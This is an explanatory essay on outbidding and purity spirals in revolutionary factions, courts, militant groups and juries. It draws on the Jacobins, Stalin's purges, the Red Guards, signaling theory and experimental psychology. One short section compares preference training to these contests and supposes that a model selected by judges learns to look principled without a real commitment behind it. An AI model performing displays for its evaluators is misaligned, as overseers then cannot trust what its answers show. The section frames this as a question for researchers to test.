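# Outbidding and purity spirals inside revolutionary factions

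## What outbidding means and where it appeared

Outbidding occurs when rivals for the same supporters, office or safety each take a more extreme position than the last. Some historians see it in revolutions where revolutionaries ended up killing their own leaders. Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a journalist and deputy in revolutionary France, is an example.

In May 1792 Brissot and his ally Armand Gensonné told the Legislative Assembly, then the French parliament, that an "Austrian committee" at the royal court was working for the enemy. A year later the journalist Camille Desmoulins, in *Fragments de l'histoire secrète de la Révolution*, accused the two men of running their own secret committee for England and Prussia. He began with a rule he credited to them, that it is absurd to ask for judicial proof of a conspiracy, because conspirators do not work in the open, and that strong indications are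 enough. Desmoulins agreed with the rule and promised indications a hundred times stronger than theirs. The Jacobin Club, the most powerful political society in Paris, voted on 19 May 1793 to print the pamphlet and send it to its affiliated clubs. Brissot was guillotined on 31 October.

Desmoulins was hostile to Brissot, so his account of what Brissot had argued may be biased, and his pamphlet was only one of the causes of Brissot's fall. But Desmoulins soon became a second example. In the pamphlet's postscript he had complained that the Committee of Public Safety, a small executive drawn from the parliament, was too soft because it had left two of Brissot's allies in the ministry. By December 1793 he was using a new newspaper, *Le Vieux Cordelier*, to call for a committee of clemency. The Committee of Public Safety, which had new members by then, joined in ordering his arrest in March 1794,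 and he was guillotined on 5 April.

### Outbidding and purity spirals

The word "outbidding" came into political science through the study of ethnic parties. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle, in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), and Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), asked what happens when several parties compete for the votes of one ethnic group. If the voters hold uncompromising views about what their group deserves and care about little else, a moderate party has to match any challenger that asks for more, or it will lose.

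In *Beyond outbidding*, Zuber (2013) traces the model to these two books and gives a test for outbidding. A new party outbids when it appeals only to its own group and makes more radical demands than its main rival, meaning the established party with the most votes in that group. An established party outbids when it makes more radical demands than it did before. Extremeness is relative in this test, so a party that demands territorial autonomy outbids one that wants only cultural autonomy but underbids one that wants to secede.

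McGauvran and Stewart (2021), in *Turning discontent into votes*, emphasize repetition, with parties adopting "ever more extreme positions to capture electoral advantage". A single radical newcomer is enough to meet Zuber's test, but in a revolution it takes a series of such moves before a position that was radical one year becomes the minimum the next.

Outbidding does not always occur, even where conditions favor it. Zuber studied Serbia because conditions there seemed to favor outbidding. Nationalism still won votes among the majority, and minority parties were easy to start because they needed 1,000 signatures instead of 10,000 and did not have to clear the 5 percent threshold for seats. Yet 18 interviews with Hungarian and Bosniak politicians in 2010 showed that their parties used a mixture of strategies. No party had softened its demands while still appealing only to its own group,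 but some had kept their demands unchanged. In Northern Ireland, according to research by Mitchell and colleagues that Zuber cites, the most successful parties spoke for one community and took pragmatic positions. Zuber argues that the original model was too quick to assume that voters are uncompromising. If they are not, a party may not win by demanding more.

The same doubt applies to revolutionary factions, whose audience was often something other than an electorate, such as a club gallery, a superior in the party or a single leader. A revolutionary who lost the bidding could also lose his life, rather than just seats, as an ethnic party would, so some people who bid high may have wanted only to be safe.

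"Purity spiral," a newer and looser term, means outbidding inside one group over a shared value, in which members punish moderation and the accepted standard keeps rising. The sociologists Bradley Campbell and Jason Manning noted the phrase in a 2018 book, and the British journalist Gavin Haynes (2020) popularized it with an essay and a BBC radio documentary. Haynes's two conditions are that a community fixes on a single value with no upper limit and that it has no single agreed interpretation of that value. Unlike a duty to pay a tenth of one's income to the party, a duty to be vigilant against traitors has no upper limit, so nobody can ever have done enough. Without an agreed interpretation, an accused member cannot prove compliance by pointing to a text or a referee, and someone can always propose a stricter reading.

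Haynes's main example is a quarrel among knitters on Instagram. Nathan Taylor started a hashtag to promote diversity in knitting, and it attracted more than 17,000 posts. The tone hardened over the following months. In January 2019, one knitter's remark that a trip to India felt like a flight to Mars drew hundreds of comments, and she issued a long apology. A wool dyer then announced a break from Instagram, citing bullying, and was widely denounced. By then, according to Haynes, staying out of the argument no longer protected anyone. Taylor eventually wrote a poem asking people to calm down, and his critics called it an act of white supremacy.

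The story is recognizable, but the term is still a label rather than a tested theory. Haynes's documentary covered two communities, knitters and young adult fiction, both already in open conflict. He did not compare them with communities that met his two conditions but stayed calm, so his account cannot show how often the conditions lead to a spiral. None of the more than 20 leading activists he approached agreed to comment, so much of the account comes from their critics. He mentions Robespierre and the Red Guards only in passing, and dates the Red Guards' campaign against traditional culture a year late.

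The two terms describe a mechanism with four parts, which can be checked against the historical record. First, no committee can directly observe a member's loyalty. Second, people therefore infer it from signals of commitment, which are visible acts or statements such as speeches and denunciations. Third, they judge each signal against what rivals are offering, so a speech that proved zeal last year may prove nothing now. This loss of value is known as signal inflation. Fourth, the group purges those who fall behind. A purge here means the expulsion, imprisonment or killing of members judged disloyal. Historians disagree about how much of the killing this mechanism explains. Patrice Gueniffey gives it a leading part in the French Terror, while others emphasize war, direction from above or fear of defeat.

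### The Jacobins, 1789–1794

The Jacobin Club grew out of meetings of deputies to the Estates-General, the assembly that Louis XVI summoned in 1789 to deal with the crown's debts. The deputies declared themselves a National Assembly in June. When they followed the king from Versailles to Paris in October, the club rented rooms in a convent of the Jacobin friars and took its nickname from them. Members debated measures there before the Assembly voted on them, and the club built a network of affiliated societies across France.

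Its early leaders wanted a constitutional monarchy. In June 1791 the king tried to flee the country, and in July most of the deputies left the club in a dispute over whether to depose him. Brissot and Maximilien Robespierre stayed. Brissot's group, the Girondins, dominated the Legislative Assembly that sat from October 1791 to September 1792, and led the campaign for war with Austria, which France declared in April 1792. An armed rising in Paris on 10 August 1792 brought down the monarchy.

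A newly elected parliament, the National Convention, abolished the monarchy in September. The Girondins had about 150 deputies and the Montagnards, the more radical group around Robespierre and Georges Danton, had about 120, according to tacotichelaar.nl's *Insurrection of 31 May*. Most of the roughly 750 deputies belonged to neither group. The Girondins' friends held most of the ministries, but the Jacobin Club expelled Brissot in October. The Convention had the king guillotined in January 1793, created the Revolutionary Tribunal in March and set up the Committee of Public Safety in April. Between 31 May and 2 June, armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and forced it to order the arrest of 29 Girondin deputies.

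Two weeks earlier, Desmoulins's pamphlet had presented the Revolution as a succession of defeats. Maury the royalist lost to Mounier, who wanted a parliament with two chambers. Mounier lost to Mirabeau, who wanted the king to have an absolute veto, and Mirabeau lost to Barnave, who would let the king only delay a law. Barnave lost to Brissot, who in Desmoulins's words wanted no veto but his own and that of his friends. Desmoulins described the process as a kind of bidding, in which schemers attacked the court more fiercely so that it would pay more to buy them off. His account is polemic rather than a record of the club's membership, since Maury never belonged to it. Desmoulins believed that the succession had ended with honest men such as Danton and Robespierre, who were both dead within fifteen months.

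After the Girondins fell, power moved to the Committee of Public Safety, which Robespierre joined in July 1793. In March 1794 the Committee moved against the followers of the journalist Jacques Hébert, who wanted more terror, and a few days later against Danton and Desmoulins, who wanted less. Hébert's fate is hard to reconcile with accounts in which only moderates lose. The Convention turned against Robespierre on 27 July 1794, and he died on the guillotine the next day. The Jacobin Club closed in November.

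### The Bolsheviks, 1917–1938

The Bolsheviks were the Russian Marxists under Vladimir Lenin who seized power in Petrograd in October 1917, or November by the modern calendar. They won a civil war, suppressed rival parties and governed through their own party, in which a small Politburo made the main decisions. In 1921 a party congress banned organized factions. The party also held a purge that year, in the milder sense that commissions reviewed the membership and expelled people they found unfit.

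Joseph Stalin became general secretary in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. After Lenin died in January 1924, Stalin defeated his rivals one after another, often with the help of allies he turned against next. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev sided with him against Leon Trotsky, and Nikolai Bukharin then sided with him against all three. By the end of 1929, Trotsky was in exile abroad, Bukharin had lost his Politburo seat, and the regime was forcing peasants into collective farms.

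In December 1934 a gunman killed Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad, and a wave of arrests followed. The Soviet government then staged three public trials of former leaders: Zinoviev and Kamenev in August 1936, Georgy Pyatakov and 16 others in January 1937, and Bukharin in March 1938. Bukharin's co-defendants included Genrikh Yagoda, who had helped prepare the first trial as head of the NKVD, the political police.

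The victims included little-known people as well as famous men. Earlier campaigns under Stalin had targeted richer peasants, private traders, clergy and former oppositionists. According to RallyPoint's *The Great Purge of Stalinist Russia*, the Great Purge added large numbers of Communist leaders, party members, Red Army soldiers and members of the intelligentsia. From August 1937, Moscow also assigned each region numbers of executions and imprisonments, called limits, for the NKVD to carry out. Stalin and the Politburo halted these mass operations in November 1938.

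### The Red Guards, 1966–1968

Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966 against officials he accused of leading China back to capitalism. Late that month, pupils at a school attached to Tsinghua University in Beijing formed the first Red Guard group. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and other leaders sent work teams into schools and universities to keep the movement under party control. Mao withdrew the teams in late July, endorsed the students, and on 18 August greeted about a million people at a rally in Tiananmen Square. Within days Red Guards were raiding homes and beating people in a campaign against the "four olds": old ideas, culture, customs and habits.

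The Red Guards never had a single organization. Groups formed school by school, and each professed complete loyalty to Mao. The Central Cultural Revolution Group, a small committee in Beijing that included Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, guided them. Many of the first Red Guards were children of party officials. By the end of 1966, the campaign had turned on officials like their parents, and newer "rebel" groups had pushed the early Red Guards aside.

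In January 1967 rebels in Shanghai overthrew the city's party leadership, and groups elsewhere tried to do the same. Mao ordered the army to support the left, but rival factions all claimed to be the left and fought one another into the summer of 1968, in some places with military weapons. On 27 July Mao sent teams of workers into Tsinghua to stop the fighting, and the next day he rebuked the leaders of the Beijing factions in person. By the end of the year the authorities were sending students to the countryside in large numbers. Like Stalin, Mao outlasted the movement and helped stop it, whereas Robespierre died in the struggle that ended the Terror.

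### Selection among an AI model's answers

Training AI models also involves choosing between displays. In preference training, a language model produces two or more answers to the same request, and human or AI judges pick the one they prefer. Developers often use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the judges would pick. They then adjust the first model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the same system, the reference model. The judges see the answers but not what produced them inside the model, much as the Jacobins heard speeches but could not inspect beliefs. If judges tend to pick the more principled-looking of two acceptable answers, training will favor looking principled, whether or not a more durable commitment lies behind it. The resemblance may end there,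 because a model in training cannot win office or face execution. Researchers can still test whether selecting for displays of commitment pushes a model to extremes.

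## Why each display of loyalty has to exceed the last

Signal inflation needs an explanation, because the standard economic theory of signaling predicts that displays settle at a fixed level. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) set out that theory using the example of employers who cannot see in advance which applicants will be productive. If productive people find studying easier, they can stay in education until the others no longer find it worthwhile to copy them. Employers can then trust a diploma even if the courses taught nothing useful. Similarly, the economist Paul Krugman, in a column partly reproduced in the blog post *The Real Inflation Crisis*, suggests that new hires at investment banks may work extremely long hours mainly to prove their commitment to making money. Such signals work only if sending them is harder on people who lack the quality than on people who have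 it.

### A display that only the sincere can afford

Suppose membership of a revolutionary club is worth 10 to anyone who holds it, and members show commitment by giving up money, evenings and old friends. A sincere member loses 1 for each unit of display and an opportunist loses 2, because the sincere member would have made some of these sacrifices anyway. An opportunist who displays 4 units loses 8 and gains 10, so he comes out ahead. At 5 units he only breaks even, so he stops imitating the sincere members. They therefore settle at 5 units, which leaves them with a net gain of 5. Their displays don't escalate further, because the audience already believes them.

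Sincere members settle at a level of display equal to the value of membership divided by the opportunist's cost per unit. That cost may fall, for instance once everyone has learned the approved phrases. If membership is worth 10 and the opportunist's cost falls to 1.25 per unit, imitation is worthwhile at any level below 8 units, so sincere members, whose own cost is 1 per unit, have to display 8 units and keep only 2. If the opportunist's cost fell all the way to 1, sincere members would have to use up the whole value of membership, and even that would not distinguish them from opportunists.

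The stakes can also rise. Brissot lost a platform when the Jacobin Club expelled him in October 1792, but within a year people on the losing side of such disputes were being executed. If membership becomes worth 40 because it protects people from arrest, and the costs stay at 1 and 2, the required level of display rises from 5 to 20.

But each of these changes moves the level only once. After the jump to 20, sincere members stay at 20. For the level to keep climbing, either the stakes must keep rising, which can happen if each round of punishment is harsher than the last, or rewards must be handed out differently.

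In the example, any level between 5 and 10 would keep opportunists out of the original club and still leave sincere members better off inside than outside. The members have no reason to exceed 5, but a leader who controls admission could demand 9 and sincere people would still join. A harsh standard is therefore not proof that rivals were outbidding one another.

### How the standard keeps rising

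In the club, everyone who reaches 5 gets the same membership. Suppose instead that the club awards one committee seat, worth 10, to whoever displays the most. Members now have to exceed their rivals, and even a small margin wins the seat. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a similar game, in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. The loser in a contest of loyalty also gives something up, because the friends he denounced are lost to him even though he didn't win the seat.

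Suppose two contenders want a seat worth 10 units to each of them, and one has spent 10 units on displays of loyalty and his rival 9. If the rival gives up, he loses 9. If he raises his total to 11 and wins the seat, he loses only 1. The first contender then faces almost the same choice, and both can end up spending more than the seat is worth before one runs out of means or nerve. People who foresee this may never start, so rewarding contenders by rank makes escalation possible but not certain.

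Some people may stay out of a contest like this. *Why honor heroes?* (Dessalles, 2024) models a population in which people attract friends through demanding displays, such as risky acts of altruism. The displays are easier for people with more of the quality they signal. Without public praise, the people with the most of that quality all make the same display, and everyone else makes none. The display settles at the level where the next person down in quality would gain nothing by matching it, much as it does in the club.

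Dessalles then let people praise the best performer they had met to draw attention to their own values. Each act of praise gave the person praised a small bonus, and these bonuses added up for the most admired people. When groups were large or praise was worth a lot, a few "heroes" in the simulations competed for praise and pushed their displays close to the highest level the model allowed. Ordinary performers stayed at a much lower level, and others still made no display at all.

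Expelling the least zealous members can explain why the minimum rises for everyone else, which rewards for those at the top do not. In a group of six whose zeal measures 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11, the average is 6. If the group expels its least zealous member each month, the average rises to 6.8 after the first expulsion, 7.5 after the second and 8.3 after the third. The member at 6, who began at the average, is now the least zealous of the three who remain, although he has not changed what he says or does.

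This escalation depends on a relative standard. With a fixed cutoff of 5, a commission would have expelled two people and stopped. It also depends on who joins. Recruits at 3 or 4 would pull the average back down and give the member at 6 some protection. The average can also rise without expulsions if moderates leave. When most of the deputies quit the Jacobin Club in July 1791, the remaining members were probably more radical on average than the old membership, even if none of them had changed his mind.

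So far the six members have not reacted to the danger. If they see the expulsions coming, the member at 4 will display 5.5 to get past the member at 5, who will then have to display more. Even if all six double their displays, one will still come last. A purge can therefore push up the displays of people who want no office and would happily have stayed at 5.

### What selection on displays picks out

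In the first example, a display of 5 identifies a sincere member with certainty. Real audiences have a harder task, because some people are better at performing. They speak powerfully, write fluently, or do not embarrass easily. Suppose that the strength of a display is the sum of commitment and performance skill, which vary independently and equally, each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If a member's display is 4 points above average, the audience cannot tell from the display how much each contributed. Its best estimate is an even split, with 2 points from extra commitment and 2 from extra skill.

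Put generally, the expected share of commitment in an unusual display is

variance of commitment ÷ (variance of commitment + variance of skill).

With equal variances, that is one half. If the variance of skill were three times as large, it would be a quarter.

The shortfall matters most for the people whom a movement is most likely to promote. If commitment and performing skill have equal variances, members at the 99th percentile for display have an average level of commitment at about the 95th percentile. Among members whose displays are equally strong, the better performers are less committed. Lack of skill accounts, on average, for half of what is missing from a weak display, so a purge based on displays will remove some sincere but awkward people and keep some fluent opportunists.

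Nobody can measure these variances in a political club, so the figure of one half is an illustration, not an estimate of how sincere the Jacobins were. But as long as skill varies, repeated selection will favor good performers along with committed ones.

### Flattery inflation

A dictator who punishes criticism hears praise from everybody, including people who hate him, so he learns little from ordinary praise. In a blog post reproduced in Isegoria's *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* (2015), the political scientist Xavier Márquez uses signaling theory to argue that a cult of personality helps with this problem by making praise harder to give. Supporters have to call the leader superhuman, and typically also have to denounce people who don't. Some of them denounce people they privately agree with, which is called false enforcement.

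The cult keeps the dictator's opponents from finding one another, because everyone is lying and anyone might denounce them. It also lets him, but not the public, roughly gauge support by comparing how extravagantly people praise him. Some people also come to believe what they are saying. But Márquez argues that this works only if the demands start small and rise in small steps, the dictator has a committed group of enforcers from the beginning, and he rewards and punishes predictably. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, partly failed because he could not reliably monitor what people said about him or punish them for it.

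*The mechanisms of cult production* (Márquez, 2020), as summarized in *Flattery inflation* (Farrell, 2025), argues that courtiers start to signal loyalty when everyone knows that the leader rewards praise and punishes its absence. In the Dominican Republic under Rafael Trujillo, painters who flattered him did well. Anonymous letters attacked newspaper columnists who failed to mention his achievements, and Trujillo wrote some of the letters himself. Competition then makes the praise more extreme, because once every courtier calls the leader great, the word no longer sets anyone apart, and an ambitious courtier has to find something stronger. Public figures in Romania called Nicolae Ceaușescu "the Celestial Body," and in 1975 Mobutu's interior minister proposed replacing the crucifixes in schools with Mobutu's image.

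Mobutu appears both as a recipient of extreme flattery and as a dictator who could not build a proper cult. Perhaps the reason is that he could watch his ministers but not the wider population. If so, flattery grows more extreme only among people whom the leader or his agents can observe.

It is less clear why humiliation should identify loyal people, since a shameless person may find absurd praise as easy to give as a true believer does. Farrell emphasizes that the praise damages the speaker's reputation with everyone except the leader. A courtier who has made himself ridiculous has fewer places to go if he deserts, which may make his loyalty believable. But that loyalty would rest on a lack of alternatives, and it might not outlast the leader's power.

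In an interview with Victoria University of Wellington, where he teaches, Márquez described audiences in Stalin's Soviet Union in which nobody wanted to be the first to stop clapping. The six members above were in the same position, because the danger for them lay in coming last. Márquez thinks flattery works poorly in New Zealand, where political competition and an open public sphere make a flatterer conspicuous. Leaders may also see through flattery. Márquez recalled that Mao had warned the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh not to trust people who shouted "Long Live Ho Chi Minh."

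Trujillo, Ceaușescu and Mobutu stand out because the flattery around them became absurd, so their cases cannot show how often competition among courtiers leads that far. Victor Shih's *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008) offers more systematic evidence about who flatters. Chinese leaders periodically launch campaigns to promote their own doctrines, and officials can repeat the slogans eagerly or sparingly. Shih analyzed official newspapers from 2000 to 2004 to see who echoed the "Three Represents," the signature doctrine of Jiang Zemin, who led the party until 2002. Jiang's protégés were more likely to do so, as one would expect if a campaign lets a leader check whether his followers are still loyal.

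This pattern later reversed. In *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in Post-Deng China*, Zeng analyzed provincial newspapers from 2005 to 2012 and found that protégés of Jiang and of his successor, Hu Jintao, were less likely to echo their own patron's campaigns. Zeng suggests that patrons had begun using the campaigns to recruit new followers rather than monitor known ones. In *Flattery at the Monkey Cage* (Abandoned Footnotes, 2018), Márquez mentions Soviet localities and organizations that also used flattery to acquire patrons.

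Signaling theory is consistent with Zeng's result, because people whose loyalty is already established have the least need to prove it. But it is also consistent with Shih's result, so the two studies test it only weakly. Both studies also concern who displayed loyalty, and neither shows that the displays grew because officials were trying to outdo one another.

### Rival militant groups

Researchers have tested theories of escalation most thoroughly on armed groups, whose attacks they can count. In a 2004 article and in *Dying to Kill* (2005), Mia Bloom argued that Palestinian factions used suicide attacks to compete for public support during the second intifada, the uprising that began in September 2000. In her account, major attacks increased support for both the tactic and the groups that used it.

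*The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) explains outbidding as a form of signaling. A population cannot tell whether a group consists of "zealots," who will fight for it, or "sellouts," who will settle with the enemy on poor terms. Attacks require sacrifice, so they are evidence of zeal. Outbidding requires at least two groups competing to lead the same side and a population unsure which of them represents its interests. These conditions have little to do with the enemy, which could explain why some groups continue attacks that win no concessions. In Peru, for example, the Shining Path took up arms in 1980, when the military gave way to an elected government, to distinguish itself from leftists who had chosen to run for office. It also assassinated members of rival leftist groups.

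People may want leaders more extreme than themselves for several reasons. Kydd and Walter suggest that a hard-line negotiator may get a better offer by refusing deals the public would have accepted. People may also fear that the enemy will never compromise and that they will need fighters. Or they may expect office to soften whoever holds it, and compensate by choosing someone more militant than they want. Desmoulins had a similar suspicion of the radicals he accused of bidding for the court's money.

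In *Palestinian Suicide Bombing Revisited*, Brym and Araj (2008) checked Bloom's evidence. They corrected six errors in her figures, then compared opinion polls from December 2000 to December 2004 with the number of suicide bombings in the month before each poll. The most serious error was a figure of 85 percent support for suicide bombing in September 2001, which measured support for other military operations. In the corrected data, support for suicide bombing tended to be higher after months with more bombings, with a correlation of 0.52 across 11 polls, just short of statistical significance. The groups did not seem to gain popularity from their bombings. Across 13 polls, the correlation between a group's bombings and its popularity was 0.02 for Fatah, the dominant secular party, and −0.12 for its Islamist rival Hamas.

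With so few polls, even a fairly strong effect could have gone undetected, so I think this weakens Bloom's evidence more than it refutes her theory. Brym and Araj instead attribute the bombings to Israeli repression, which made other tactics riskier. They point out that repression had intensified before the uprising's first suicide bombing in 2000, before the first by a secular organization in 2001 and before the first by Fatah in 2002.

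Cross-country studies disagree about whether outbidding increases violence. Findley and Young's *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?* (2012) found "scant support" for the idea that it increases suicide terrorism in global data from 1970 to 2004, and even less for terrorism in general. Conrad and Greene objected that most such tests count attacks, whereas competition should have a clearer effect on the kind of attacks groups carry out. A group that wants attention may do better with one shocking attack than with several routine ones. Conrad and Spaniel's *The Evidence* (2021), using data on every country from 1970 to 2015, did find support for the hypothesis in the total amount of violence. But Conrad and Spaniel measured competition by the number of active groups, and more groups can produce more violence simply because each adds its own. A weak state may also allow both more groups and more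 violence.

In *Tug of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025) offer a reason for the mixed results. A stronger competitor can spur a rival to fight harder, but it can also convince the rival that the contest is not worth fighting. The two effects may cancel out in an average across many conflicts. To separate them, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco built a model of Hamas and Fatah in which each group decides every month whether to attack. An attack has an immediate downside for the attacker, but it pulls public opinion toward them, and each group wants to be more popular than the other. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted the model to attack records and Palestinian opinion surveys from 1994 to 2018, then used it to calculate how each group would behave if it expected the other never to attack.

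Competition from Hamas made Fatah 34 percent more violent than it would otherwise have been. Between 1994 and 2001, the period of the Oslo peace process, competition from Fatah made Hamas about 4 percent less violent. Fatah often led by 30 percentage points in those years, and its attacks were rarer than those of Hamas but shifted opinion more. Once Fatah's lead had shrunk, competition made Hamas more violent too.

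The reduction is small, about one percentage point in the monthly probability of an attack, and it comes from a comparison with a hypothetical scenario. The model is also a poor fit for a cluster of attacks that Hamas carried out when its popularity was near its lowest. Hamas may have meant those attacks to wreck the peace talks rather than to win support. Still, the model fits the record better than either a model in which the groups do not compete for popularity or one in which they retaliate for each other's attacks.

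Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco acknowledge that counting groups and attacks cannot refute the outbidding theory if competition can raise violence, lower it or leave it unchanged. This is a weakness, but the theory does imply more specifically that outbidding between revolutionary factions should be fiercer when both sides have a real chance of winning than when one is far ahead. Direct fighting may also change the incentives. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco discuss evidence that militant groups aim a smaller share of their attacks at civilians as they attack one another more.

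### Ethnic parties

The minority parties that Zuber studied in Serbia are one of several cases in which electoral competition did not lead to extremes. The political scientist Kanchan Chandra argued in 2005 that outbidding models wrongly assume each voter has a single, fixed ethnic identity. In India, a voter belongs to several groups, through caste, language, religion and region. A party that makes extreme demands for one language group may therefore lose the partners it needs for a caste alliance. Chandra concluded that ethnic parties can sustain a democracy where institutions encourage several dimensions of identity, and that institutions destabilize it when they restrict ethnic politics to one dimension.

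Voters in Northern Ireland had one dominant division. In *Extremist outbidding in ethnic party systems is not inevitable*, Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary (2009) argue that power sharing changed what parties could gain from that division. Because the main parties of both communities could expect to govern together, a voter could choose a party that firmly defended his own side and still want it to bargain over budgets. They call the parties that offered this combination "ethnic tribune" parties.

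A revolutionary accused of disloyalty usually could not defend himself by pointing to other strengths, because his colleagues judged him on loyalty alone. He usually could not safely concede either, because no rule guaranteed the losing faction a share of power.

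## How debate and fear of suspicion favor harsher positions

A group can become harsher even when its members have nothing to compete for and no reason to fear one another. When mock jurors discuss how much a company should pay as punishment, they tend to agree on a higher amount than the typical juror favored beforehand.

### Deliberating about money

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, reported this result from more than 500 six-person mock juries, with over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens in total. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, reused the same juries and described the experiment. A survey firm recruited the jurors in Phoenix, Arizona, and paid them $35 each. Each jury considered one of 15 cases. In one, a parked freight train had kept the gates down at a crossing for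 over an hour, and a second train hit a driver who went around them. A trial jury had already ordered the railroad to pay her $200,000 in compensation. The mock jurors had to decide on punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish the company.

Each juror recorded a private judgment before the discussion. The juries' dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier figures, a pattern Schkade and colleagues called a severity shift. Of the juries that awarded anything, 27 percent awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had recorded.

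Part of a jury's shift above the median can happen without anyone being persuaded. Suppose six jurors start at $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million. Their median is $150,000, but if they average their figures they will award $975,000, because one very large number pulls the average up and nobody can go below zero to offset it. Averaging cannot explain the 27 percent, though. The average of different figures is always below the highest one, so something else must have moved people in those juries toward the top figure or past it.

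Schkade and colleagues also collected ratings of how severe the punishment should be. Discussion lowered the low ratings and raised the high ones.

In experiments, discussion usually moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned, a tendency called group polarization. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, found that groups discussing hypothetical dilemmas recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended alone. Later experiments found that some dilemmas made groups more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that discussion improved French students' already favorable opinion of Charles de Gaulle and worsened their already unfavorable opinion of Americans.

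Psychologists have two main explanations for why debate pushes groups toward more extreme positions. If most members lean one way, most of their arguments will too, so everyone hears new reasons to go further. Members may also want to be at least as committed as the others to whatever the group values, so they shift further when they discover that others feel more strongly than they do. The second explanation is close to outbidding, although members gain only a favorable comparison with the others.

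Polarization alone would have made low awards lower, as it did with low ratings. Schkade and colleagues attribute the rise in dollar verdicts to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror who wants more can say that a rich company will not notice $100,000. A juror who wants less usually agrees that the company deserves punishment, so he has to explain why a particular sum is enough, and the facts of the case rarely point to one. A rating scale limits this advantage because nobody can ask for more than the highest rating, whereas a juror can always propose a larger award.

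Revolutionary assemblies often had to decide on numbers, such as how many suspects to arrest or officials to dismiss. If the same asymmetry applied to these decisions, the numbers could have gradually risen without anyone trying to outdo a rival.

Exxon helped pay for this research while it was fighting a punitive award over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so a finding that discussion inflates awards was useful to the company. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2008, the justices cited the article in a footnote but declined to rely on it because of the funding, according to an excerpt in the blog post *Exxon-tainted research?*. In *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, Epstein and Clarke (2010) argue that courts should judge research by scientific standards such as reliability and transparency, not solely by who paid for it.

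That seems right, but the funding is still a good reason to want other people to repeat the result with new juries. Karpowitz and colleagues did not do this, since they used the original juries to study a question about race. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, an earlier study of simulated civil trials, also found that deliberation affected awards. In the experiments in *Crowdsourcing punishment* (2019), people in the roles of victims and jurors punished more when a larger share of their group favored punishment, by as much as 40 percentage points. Those experiments concern conformity, which could restrain people in a lenient group as easily as it provokes them in a severe one, so they do not show that the arguments for severity are better.

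### When discussion favors leniency

In criminal cases, jury discussion usually helps the defendant. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that mock jurors who favored acquittal had more influence than an equally large faction that favored conviction. They then ran two experiments with juries that began split two against two. In the first, the advantage for acquittal was about as large among people from the community as among college students.

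The second experiment varied the standard of proof. Some juries could convict only if they had no reasonable doubt, while others had to decide which side the evidence favored. The lenient factions won more often under the reasonable-doubt standard, but neither side had an advantage under the other.

The reasonable doubt standard makes it easier to argue for acquittal, because a lenient juror needs only one doubt that the others cannot dismiss. But when MacCoun and Kerr asked some participants to list arguments for each verdict privately instead of deliberating, those participants did not become more lenient. Thinking of the arguments was apparently not enough without other people to press them.

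Evidence from real juries is less clear. A few field studies found no advantage for acquittal, or even one for conviction. In *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, Kerr and MacCoun (2012) reanalyzed three of them after correcting what they considered a bias in the coding. The advantage for acquittal reappeared, though it was smaller than in the laboratory. They suggest that the evidence in real trials is more often lopsided, so discussion changes less. They were defending their own earlier finding, so an independent reanalysis would be more convincing.

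The benefit of discussion may also depend on who the defendant is. MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, found that a defendant's looks did not affect mock jurors before deliberation, but afterward they were more inclined to acquit an attractive defendant. An earlier study by Kaplan and Miller found that deliberation can eliminate such biases, so discussion can evidently either correct a prejudice or bring it out.

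Whether debate favors severity therefore depends on what the group is deciding and on which side has to prove its case. Desmoulins gave up the standard of reasonable doubt, which helps the lenient side, when he agreed that strong indications were enough to establish a conspiracy. But MacCoun and Kerr's experiment suggests that dropping this standard would only leave the two sides evenly matched. For severity to win regularly, lenient speakers must face some further disadvantage. In a revolutionary assembly they often did, because anyone who defended a suspect could come under suspicion too.

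### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran defines preference falsification as expressing a preference one doesn't hold because of social pressure. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) uses the Soviet Union as one example. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) summarizes his argument that people hid their opposition partly because their neighbors might denounce them, although the neighbors were also feigning enthusiasm out of the same fear.

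When many people misrepresent their views, it is hard to know what others think. Centola and colleagues cite research by the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman, who found that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated how many other whites supported segregation. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but assume that most others accept it.

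Kuran also emphasized how quickly such support can collapse. Suppose ten members of a club privately oppose its policy. One will speak out whatever the others do. Two more will speak once they have heard two critics, and the remaining seven need to hear three, four, and so on up to nine. The first critic speaks, nobody joins him, and the club looks almost unanimous. Now suppose one of the two people who needed to hear two critics becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, which prompts a third person to speak, then a fourth, and soon all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion of the policy has changed.

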